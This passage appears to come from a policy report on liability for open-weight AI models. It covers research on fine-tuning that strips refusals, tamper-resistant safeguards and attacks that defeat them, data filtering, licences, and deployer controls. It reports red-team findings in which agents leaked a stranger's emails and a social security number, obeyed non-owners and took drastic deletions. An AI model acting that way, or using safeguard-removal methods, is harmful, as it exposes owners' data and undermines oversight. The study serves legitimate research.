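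| Frontier AI Product Liability Act; model bill | Developer stays the manufacturer unless it could not foresee the change | Joint and several liability if the model is defective and its conduct contributed | Foreseeable removal of safeguards does not excuse the developer |
| ARCH Act; model bill | Frontier developer stays strictly liable for catastrophes | Nothing under this Act | Strict liability for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release |
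| AI Agent Accountability Act; announced October 2026 | Depends on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable | Knowing that its agent will recklessly cause hacking damage | Unclear whether removable safeguards are reasonable |
| CLAIM Act; discussion draft | Unsettled | Depends on whether the builder of an agent counts as its developer | Unclear whether the agent belongs to the model's developer |
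| RISE Act; Senate bill of 2025 | Developer must keep its documentation current to stay immune | Professionals remain answerable to their clients | Same disclosure conditions |

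## Experiments on safeguards that resist removal

Under several of these laws and bills, a developer's responsibility depends on what it could have done better. The same is true in American design claims, where the claimant usually has to show that a safer design was feasible. Researchers have been trying for several years to build lasting safeguards into open-weight models. They have had some success at keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, but very little at making its refusals permanent.

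### Refusals lost by accident

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) tested whether a business could accidentally damage a model's safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, on harmless, widely used datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating.

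| Harmless training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0%, 18.8% |

Deliberate attacks raised the rate much further, to about 80% for Llama and above 90% for GPT-3.5. But the accidental loss was still large. After one pass through Alpaca, Llama went from fully answering about one harmful request in 300 to one in six. The researchers had used the officially recommended training settings, and more aggressive settings generally weakened the safeguards further. Malware and fraud were among the categories where the safeguards weakened most.

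An easy partial remedy is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. When the researchers did this with the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5's rate after training was about 20% instead of 31.8%, still well above the original 5.5%. A firm can do this itself if it knows about the problem, and a developer can make it easier by publishing suitable examples.

These results make it hard for a developer to claim that it could not have foreseen variant A, in which the logistics firm weakens the safeguards by training the model on shipping records. They are less useful for showing that the weakened safeguards caused the harm, because the researchers measured whether a model answers harmful requests, and nobody at the logistics firm made one. A model that refuses less may also be more likely to break into a website on its own initiative, but this experiment didn't test that.

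### Training against simulated attackers

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards last with a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first suppresses some area of knowledge in a finished model. It then simulates an attacker who tries to restore that knowledge with a short burst of fine-tuning, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. It repeats this hundreds of times. In simplified form, the training minimises

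a × (the attacker's success after a simulated attack) + b × (the loss of general ability),

where a and b set the importance of each goal. The attacker succeeds to the extent that the attacked model makes confident predictions about dangerous text, so TAR pushes the model towards guesswork. The second term is necessary because a developer could make any model perfectly tamper-resistant by replacing its weights with noise.

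The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are not dangerous in themselves. Guessing gives a score of 25%. On the biology questions, the ordinary model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. The researchers then attacked the TAR model in 26 ways, mostly by fine-tuning it for 500 steps (updates of the weights). Its average score rose only to 35.2%, while models protected by four rival methods ended between 61% and 66%. On chemistry and cybersecurity, the TAR models stayed below 29%.

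This protection lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model whose refusals were protected with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

Even the result on knowledge proved fragile. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the model and code released by TAR's creators to repeat three of their attacks on biology knowledge. They ran each attack five times, changing only the randomness in training. Some attack runs failed, as TAR's creators had reported, but the best run of each attack raised the biology score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. An average is therefore a poor measure of security, because an attacker can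 keep trying and needs to succeed only once. RepNoise, another defence, had the same weakness.

Qi and colleagues also found that the first TAR model still had much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. It scored about 25% on questions in the standard test format, but more than 45% on the same questions in a chat format. TAR's creators released a corrected version without this problem, but few businesses would want to build an agent on it. It often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and 21.1% on programming, compared with 54.7%. It also complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to weapons.

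According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's creators originally claimed that it resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version of their paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims and compare safeguards with safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and nobody takes the rating to mean that the safe is impregnable. A similarly specific claim about a safeguard would also be useful in court, because another expert could repeat the test.

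### Longer attacks on newer defences

Developers now have many more defences to choose from. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen and tested six of them on four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. Some of these defences are designed to stop harmful training from having any effect. Others let it take effect but are designed to make it ruin the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

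The researchers continued the same harmful training for longer than such tests usually last, up to 3,375 steps, instead of designing a special attack for each defence. They tested six defences on four models at three training intensities, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1 by how useful a model's answers are to someone with a harmful request, rose by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest intensity, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

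The defence VAA produced the best result on the model Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But the defended Zephyr scored only 0.425 on general ability before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose despite VAA, and general ability collapsed. This might count as a success for the defence, since the attacker gets a poor model, but a firm that damaged its own model by accident would be unlikely to consider it one.

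Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to an imbalance between developer and attacker. The developer must commit to a defence before release, based on a limited picture of the attacker, who can then choose how long to train. The researchers ran each combination only once, with one set of harmful data, so the exact figures are uncertain. They also cannot say whether VAA would have held on Zephyr in an even longer attack. Still, 72 results in the same direction are unlikely to be a coincidence.

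*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to fine-tune it or otherwise alter its weights to get around its safeguards, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal workings with fewer resources. This complicates New York's modification defence, which depends on someone having changed the product after sale. If the weights on the deployer's server match the published file, the developer would have to argue that changing how the model is run counts as altering it.

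An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that an attacker may have an AI model to help with the engineering. In that case, tamper resistance mainly increases the effort an attack takes. This seems right, and that effort will probably fall as models improve at engineering.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The methods above start with a model that has already learned something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent the model from learning it, by removing biology text that might help someone develop a weapon from its training data. The removed text covered subjects such as dual-use virology, bioterrorism and the genetic engineering of viruses. As in WMDP, they used specialist knowledge as a stand-in for the truly dangerous kind.

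Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and lets it through if it contains fewer than two. More than 90% of documents pass this search. A small language model then selects which of the rest to remove. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skips the second stage and removes every document flagged by the search. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. A milder version used only the search in the main phase but both stages in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Running the small language model took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

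The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that prevents a model from comparing the possible answers.

They then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed, fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing defences. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after the main training. A business could therefore fine-tune a filtered model on its own records without accidentally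 restoring the dangerous biology knowledge.

An attacker could still run 10,000 steps, because each attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main obstacle. They cite an estimate that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The argument is persuasive for amateur attackers, who may lack the expertise to collect the right texts. It is less reassuring for a government laboratory, though such a laboratory may not need the model's help.

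The filter fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they gave a filtered model the abstract, it answered well, much like an unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking made models resist answering even when given the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the text with a search tool can also read it without a model. This is less reassuring for agents, since businesses use them to find information and act on it.

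The experiment has other limits. The models were small, had no training as chatbots or agents, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. Teaching models false biology, which the researchers hoped would strengthen the effect, did not work. Nobody can yet be sure that filtering works as well, or has as few drawbacks, in a model a hundred times larger.

### What remains when the refusals are gone

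A developer that cannot make refusals last can still test what its model does without them, using free software published with *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). The software estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it complies with by the share of WMDP questions it answers correctly. A model that answers 85% of the questions correctly but complies with only 5% of the requests scores 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04. If its refusals are removed and it complies with 95% of the requests, its score rises to about 0.81, even though it answers no more questions correctly than before. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores.

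Researchers compared original Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with versions stripped of their safeguards. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. Stripping hardly changed what the models knew. Biology scores rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, so removing the safeguards added more danger in larger models. A developer that tests only the intact versions would see little difference in danger between its small and large models, and could badly underestimate the large one.

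The score is rough, because a model may be less accurate on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in WMDP. But it measures something developers were neglecting. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed public documents from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek and found no sign that these companies had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested what a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They retrained the model to bring its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its performance on general tests, and then trained it further in biology and hacking. In biology, the retrained model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and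 about the same as o3 on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its threshold for high risk, and it concluded that gpt-oss would add little to what people could do with existing open-weight models.

That comparison could mislead if every developer relied on it. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming decisive. A defendant who argues that similar models were already available may have a good point about causation, since the attacker could have used one of those. The same argument is a weaker answer to a charge of carelessness, because every developer in the series could make it.

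OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. The researchers compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had no substantial effect. This is consistent with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove all the relevant text, because a model trained on half as many documents on a subject can presumably still learn most of the facts. A developer's statement that it "filtered the training data" is therefore worth little without evidence that the model failed to learn the material.

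### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Dangerous biological knowledge consists largely of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Hacking depends much more on ordinary skills, such as writing code, reading error messages and navigating websites. If a developer removed all text teaching these skills from the training data, the resulting model would not be worth building an agent on.

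In an OpenAI experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises, but its scores on professional-level challenges barely improved. In harder tests on simulated networks, no version of the model solved anything without hints. Most failures happened for reasons that had little to do with security, as the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Removing the refusals made no difference either, because the original model had never refused these exercises.

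In 2025, these weaknesses were a reason to think the release was fairly safe. They were not a lasting safeguard, because developers work hard to fix them in order to sell better agents. AISI found that open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on hacking, which suggests that such weaknesses can quickly stop being a reason for reassurance.

A developer could remove text about cyberattacks from the training data and keep ordinary programming material. But the model would still learn the general skills that hacking mostly depends on, and it would be less useful to security staff, who need much of the same knowledge to protect their systems.

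Filtering training data also does little to reduce an agent's willingness to break in. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from "propensities", such as a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests. When researchers on other projects removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues further tested models from one of these projects and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning any better. They suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it, and that a bad tendency, unlike a recipe, doesn't depend on precise facts.

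The break-in at the supplier's warehouse mostly required the ordinary skill to notice a flaw in a booking page and a willingness to exploit it. The agent in the Australian gym case needed even less skill. An agent that lacks a technical detail can often look it up with the browser its deployer has given it, and filtering is least effective as a safeguard when the missing information is in front of the model.

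### What a court or regulator could fairly demand

Filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of training data is plausibly a feasible safer design. A large developer that trains a new general-purpose model could fairly be expected to do it, or to explain why it did not. Filtering takes little computing power, and a small model trained on filtered data lost nothing measurable outside biology. The developer should still be able to present evidence that filtering would make a much larger model worse at legitimate medical research. Because a developer can't filter data after a model has learned from it, the expectation is weaker for models whose training began before O'Brien and colleagues published their results in August 2025, and it makes no sense for a firm that downloads a finished model.

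No developer can currently promise that a model's refusals will survive a determined attacker. A claimant who presented TAR as the safer alternative would have to explain why its protection failed in repeated tests and why the model trained with it could no longer do school mathematics. This doesn't automatically excuse the developer, because the claimant can still argue that releasing the weights was itself careless.

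Accidental damage to safeguards calls for a different standard, because a developer may be unable to prevent it but can easily measure it. The developer could fine-tune its model on several kinds of ordinary business data, repeat each run a few times, and check how often the model then complies with harmful requests. It could also give the model agent tasks in which breaking a rule would be the quickest way to succeed. These tests require no scientific breakthrough and cost little compared with training the model. A developer that recommends fine-tuning but skips such tests would be exposed to liability in much the same way as the manufacturer of the post hole digger.

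Regulators could ask developers to report, in a standard form, which attacks a safeguard withstood, for how long and over how many attempts. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring the model's general ability throughout the attack and putting an undefended model through the same training for comparison. These checks would expose a defence that works only by making the model useless. The report would also need a date, because attacks improve.

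In the logistics example, these standards would help the supplier mainly in variant A. The supplier could argue that the developer should have measured how office paperwork affected the refusals and told its users, and that the logistics firm would then have tested more than paperwork. In variants B and C, someone removed the refusals on purpose, and the supplier could not point to a design that would have prevented this. Filtering out hacking material might have made the agent somewhat less likely to find the flaw. Limiting the agent to a list of websites and of actions it could take there would have been a more dependable precaution, and only the firm could have imposed those limits.

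## Licences and model cards: do the developer's terms reach the deployer?

A developer that cannot make a model's safeguards last can still set rules for the model's use and disclaim responsibility for the results. It does this mainly through a licence, which sets the legal terms for using the weights, and a model card, which describes the model on a hosting site. These documents work best when a firm downloads the model directly from its developer, and badly after other people have altered and re-uploaded it. They cannot take away the rights of a victim who never saw them.

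### A permissive licence and a restrictive one

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, on 223 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. The licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the work for any purpose. The developer supplies the work "without warranties or conditions of any kind", and users are "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing" it. Anyone who passes on an altered version must include the licence, keep certain notices and mark the files they changed. The stranger in variant C would therefore have had to mark the altered files, but not to explain that the change removed the safeguards.

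Google's terms for its Gemma models are stricter. They also disclaim warranties, but an accompanying policy prohibits harmful, illegal and deceptive uses, and Google may restrict use by anyone who breaks it. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), anyone who passes on Gemma or a model derived from it must give recipients "a copy of this Agreement". They must also make the use restrictions an enforceable part of their own agreement with the next user. A "responsible AI" licence reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023) imposes the same duty.

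Western developers are moving away from such terms. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have switched to Apache 2.0, though older models presumably keep their old licences. Some leading Chinese developers are becoming more restrictive, mainly towards businesses that run models for others. If such a business has revenue above $20 million over 12 months, Moonshot AI requires it to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially (Willison, 2026). Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 requires such businesses to pass a Z.AI security review if their revenue exceeds $10 billion.

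Z.AI's clause seems a sensible use of a licence, because it targets a few large hosts that can monitor their customers and are easy to find. It does not apply to the logistics firm, which runs the model on its own servers for its own use.

### The victim never agreed

A contract normally binds only those who agree to it. The supplier in the logistics example never downloaded the model, so it gave up no rights against the developer or the firm. The liability clause in Apache 2.0 excludes liability only "to You", meaning whoever uses the permissions in the licence.

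Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) cap the company's liability for a free service at $50, including towards "any third party". The cap does not cover gross negligence or recklessness, and a court is unlikely to apply it to a supplier that never accepted the terms. The EU's Product Liability Directive expressly prevents manufacturers from using such clauses against victims, and some American bills would void contract terms that shift liability.

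A disclaimer matters more after the deployer has paid the victim. If the logistics firm compensates the supplier and then asks the developer for a share, the developer can reply that the firm accepted the risk under Apache 2.0. This defence may fail if the developer was grossly negligent or if national law doesn't allow the exclusion. Otherwise, the licence leaves the loss with the deployer without reducing what the victim can claim.

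Restrictions on use might still help the developer indirectly. If the licence prohibited removing the safeguards, the firm in variant B would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. But the same prohibition would also be evidence that the developer expected people to remove them, which would help a victim who has to prove foreseeability.

### Can the developer enforce its restrictions?

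Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that most use restrictions would be hard to enforce. These licences depend on copyright because they permit copying that it would otherwise forbid. It is doubtful that anyone owns copyright in a model's weights, since copyright requires a human author and they are produced by an automated training process. Chae and colleagues note that there is no settled precedent.

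Without copyright, the developer must rely on a contract and show that the user agreed to it. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. A developer can require people to accept its terms and give contact details before they download the model. But *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this records who obtained the model without controlling what they do with it. Someone who downloads a re-uploaded copy may never see the developer's terms.

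Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, grants broad rights without limiting how people use the work, so Chae and colleagues expect it often to override any conflicting use policy that a developer adds. Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500 models, mostly use Apache 2.0. Alibaba has also published a usage policy for them, but neither their model cards nor the licence mentions it, so it would be hard to argue that a firm using the models had agreed to it.

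Even when the terms are enforceable, the developer may not enforce them, because it usually can't see a breach. Henderson and Lemley describe a lawsuit against companies that had modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than the models' developers, brought the case.

### Restrictions that disappear in altered copies

A use restriction can guide deployers only if people keep restating it when they upload altered versions. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they do, using 2,142,823 public model repositories collected from Hugging Face in October 2025. The researchers used tags, model cards and names to identify which models were derived from others, and found about a million links. They then used a program to search the licences for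 restrictions, such as bans on surveillance or malware. The program classified 95% of a checked sample of 200 licences correctly.

The researchers started with 1,916 original models that had such restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. A step could be fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another. Visible restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps. If the decline followed the fitted curve exactly, about 59% of models would still have a visible restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

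Xu and colleagues also measured how often public documents were enough to determine whether restrictions applied. The measure includes models with clearly permissive terms and treats the family tree differently, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for visible restrictions. The documents were enough for 38% of models one step from the original. At two to four steps the share was sometimes above half, perhaps because people prefer to build on well-documented models, but it fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven.

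The researchers emphasise that, in their view, at least 80% of models more than seven steps from the original are impossible to audit from public documents. The first step probably matters more to deployers. The terms of most models are already unclear after that step, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 7% of downloads go to models two or more steps from the original.

Some people who publish derivative models replace the original terms instead of omitting them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* finds that when the licence on a Gemma derivative changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences that don't contain Gemma's restrictions. Deployers also usually drop the terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), only 0.4% of software projects that used models with specialised machine-learning licences kept the obligations in those licences.

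A missing restriction may still apply legally, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, but the next user is unlikely to discover it. Their results also cover only the documents, not how the models behave. A copy of a model may have kept or lost its refusals of harmful requests, whether or not its licence repeats the restrictions.

### What model cards leave out

A deployer could learn from the model card how the model behaves. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

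| What the model came with | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific information | 75.2% |
| A permissive licence | 61.4% |
| An acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

These figures probably make safety documentation look better than it is, because the researchers searched for keywords and some were very broad. For example, a card that mentioned a model's "capabilities" counted as covering chemical, biological or nuclear risks.

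Many model cards include a warning that the model may produce harmful content but omit how the developer tested it, which failures occurred, and when the safeguards weaken. They also rarely list which other models influenced it, for instance by generating its training data. A business cannot use such a card to decide what to test before it gives the model access to email and payments.

Popularity is a poor guide to the quality of a model card. Among the 500 models, Chae and colleagues found essentially no relationship between downloads and the number of safety-related terms. Research cited in *Learning From the Best* (2026), however, found better documentation among the 1,000 most downloaded models than among the 1,000 least downloaded. A firm can therefore expect better documentation for a well-known model than for an obscure one, but it may still be inadequate.

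Chae and colleagues propose a separate "safety card". The developer would report whether it had tested how fine-tuning affects the safeguards, how little effort it took to bypass them, and whether it had evaluated the model as an agent. Anyone who altered the model would have to retest it and update or replace the card. This would give the logistics firm in variant A much of the warning it needed. However, the card would be voluntary, and fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from completing it.

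### What hosts require and remove

Hugging Face makes uploaders "solely responsible" for their content and tells users they download it at their own risk. Its terms prohibit removing references to an existing licence, but uploaders do not have to name the model they started from, and Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* marks that field as optional. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent.

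Hugging Face also has content rules, which ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) summarises. Uploaders must take steps to minimise the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The policy prohibits malicious code and content designed to gain unauthorised access to computer systems. Hugging Face can remove content that breaks the rules and suspend the uploader's account.

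The ban on hacking tools does not clearly cover a general-purpose model that has only had its refusals removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 uncensored language models openly shared on platforms such as Hugging Face. The count is an estimate, because the researchers found the models with a program trained on a small set of labelled examples. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says on its page *Hugging Face* that the platform's partner Protect AI scans models for malicious code and shows users the results before they download. Such a scan would not detect missing refusals.

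Hosts can enforce a licence without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, because its political use violated the licence of an upstream component. But enforcement is uneven. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine leading image-editing apps on the site, and seven undressed the person in a picture after one simple request. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the European Commission said it was examining the findings.

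Removing a model from one site may also just move it to another. When the hosting site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Someone whose stripped model was removed from Hugging Face could likewise try uploading it to ModelScope, the hosting site founded by Alibaba.

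Better records might be easier to achieve than complete removal. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which models without a licence inherit their parent's terms. It barely helped when the host applied it to half of those models, because many had no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring a declaration for every model worked better. When the host applied this second rule to 75% of the models that lacked clear terms, it took about 20 steps on average, instead of seven, for at least 80% of models to become impossible to audit. However, the simulation labelled models with no traceable terms as restricted by default, which makes the records more complete but not necessarily correct.

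A host could also test the models itself. After its audit, AI Forensics built a prototype to automatically find apps that can produce nonconsensual sexual images. Hugging Face could send language models a standard set of harmful requests and publish how many they answer. Testing nearly three million repositories would be expensive, but the site could start with the most popular ones.

### Could the firm in variant C have known?

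A label such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", both terms for models without refusals, would have warned the firm. The firm is harder to blame if the stranger used an ordinary name and copied the original model card. It would then have read about safeguards that no longer existed, and Hugging Face's routine requirements would not necessarily have exposed the deception.

The firm could still have protected itself easily by downloading the model from the developer's own account or comparing its copy with the official files. A mismatch wouldn't prove that anyone had removed the safeguards, since compressing a model also changes its files. But the firm could also have given the copy a few hundred harmful requests and counted the refusals, which takes far less work than building an agent. A business that connects a stranger's model to a payment account without any such check looks careless, even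 if the model card misled it.

Better documents would therefore make it harder for the firm to claim ignorance. A compulsory question about altered safeguards would get useful answers from people who openly publish uncensored models, but an uploader who wanted to hide the change could lie, so a test by the host would be more dependable. Better documents would probably prevent more harm in variant A, where nobody wanted to lose the safeguards.

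## Evidence on the controls deployers build

A safety card helps only if the firm that reads it acts on it. Much of the law described so far assumes that deployers can restrict, monitor and stop their agents, and holds them responsible if they don't. The AI Act, for example, requires firms that run high-risk systems to assign human oversight, monitor the systems and keep logs. Researchers who tested parts of this assumption have found that basic controls exist and often work, but that many people who run models themselves leave them out. They have much less evidence on ordinary businesses.

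### What the makers of agents disclose

Many firms will buy an agent instead of building one, so their controls depend partly on what the seller provides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and thirteen were platforms businesses use to automate work. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public sources and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. MATS, a research training programme, paid stipends to two of the researchers.

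| Control or test | What public sources showed for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Internal safety tests | 25 disclosed no results |
| Safety tests by outsiders | Documented for 3, no information for 23 |
| Isolation in a sandbox or virtual machine | Documented for 9 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | Documented for 20 |
| A record of what the agent did | Detailed for 10, only summarised reasoning for 6 |

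These figures measure what companies disclose, and their actual controls may be better. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they confirmed an absence. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries on safety and social impact. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the results, and companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. But a business choosing an agent can't rely on tests it doesn't know about, so for that business they are little better than no tests. They could matter more in court, where a judge can order the seller to produce the results.

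Four autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Staff may hesitate to do either over a single odd action, especially if other work depends on the same platform.

Human approval also covers only some actions. Some coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Two of the browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to intervene once a task had started. Requiring approval for payments would not have protected the supplier in the logistics example, because the agent caused the harm in a booking system without needing to spend anything.

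The business platforms leave many of these choices to the customer. Seven of the thirteen describe optional guardrails but no sandboxing. HubSpot's platform requires approval for actions by default, but customers can turn off this requirement, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product, in which the platform's provider cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. The index lists the controls available to customers but does not record which ones they used.

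The index also has little evidence on open-weight models, since nearly all its agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers also left out agents that companies build for internal use, which would be enough to exclude the logistics firm's agent. The index cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That figure measures adoption and doesn't show what controls the organisations had built. Staufer and colleagues also caution that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

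### Six agents and twenty testers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave when strangers give them orders, which public documents cannot show. The team set up six agents with OpenClaw, the program from the gym case, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks interacting with them and trying to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account and access to the chat service Discord.

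Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files, and its web interface required a login token. But the agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also use their tools without restriction and rewrite their own instructions.

The researchers counted at least ten significant security breaches. The table lists some of the failures with a control that might have prevented or limited each one. The last column is partly judgement, because the researchers did not repeat the tests with those controls in place.

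| What happened | Model | A control that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to delete a stranger's confidential email, an agent wiped its own email set-up, and the message survived on the mail server | Kimi K2.5 | A tool for deleting one email, or the owner's approval for drastic steps |
| An agent gave a tester a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the tester | Kimi K2.5 | A rule on who may see the owner's mail |
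| Agents listed, created and transferred files for people who were not their owners | Claude Opus 4.6 | A rule on who may give commands |
| Two agents kept answering each other for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens | Kimi K2.5 | A limit on time or spending |
| About ten emails with large attachments put an email server out of action | Claude Opus 4.6 | A storage limit and a warning to the owner |

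Most of these controls are ordinary. Email systems and file servers have had permissions and storage limits for decades, and deployers can use these controls without understanding a model's weights. This supports the view that deployers should be responsible for a large share of agent failures.

Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could probably fix from those that may require a different design. They put prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, in the second group. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, so it can't reliably identify which instructions to follow. A deployer can't remove this weakness, but it can limit what the agent can do after a successful attack.

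Permissions alone might not have prevented one agent's error of judgement. The agent refused when a tester asked directly for a social security number contained in an email, but disclosed the number when asked for the whole email. Training had apparently taught the model to recognise a suspicious question, but not to recognise the same information in a different request. A filter on outgoing messages could have caught the number, since social security numbers have a fixed format, but a filter for confidential business plans would be much harder to write.

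Some agents also behaved well. One refused to forge the sender of an email, although the tester repeatedly called it a harmless exercise. An agent on Kimi K2.5 declined to alter stored emails directly, although it shared storage with the mail server and could have done so. Another agent noticed that a tester was probing its files and warned a second agent, which said it would stop complying. Owners were also able to intervene. After a tester pressed one agent into agreeing to leave the chat server, one message from its owner reversed the decision. Another owner shut down an agent that seemed stuck in an endless conversation, although a person turned out to have been prompting it.

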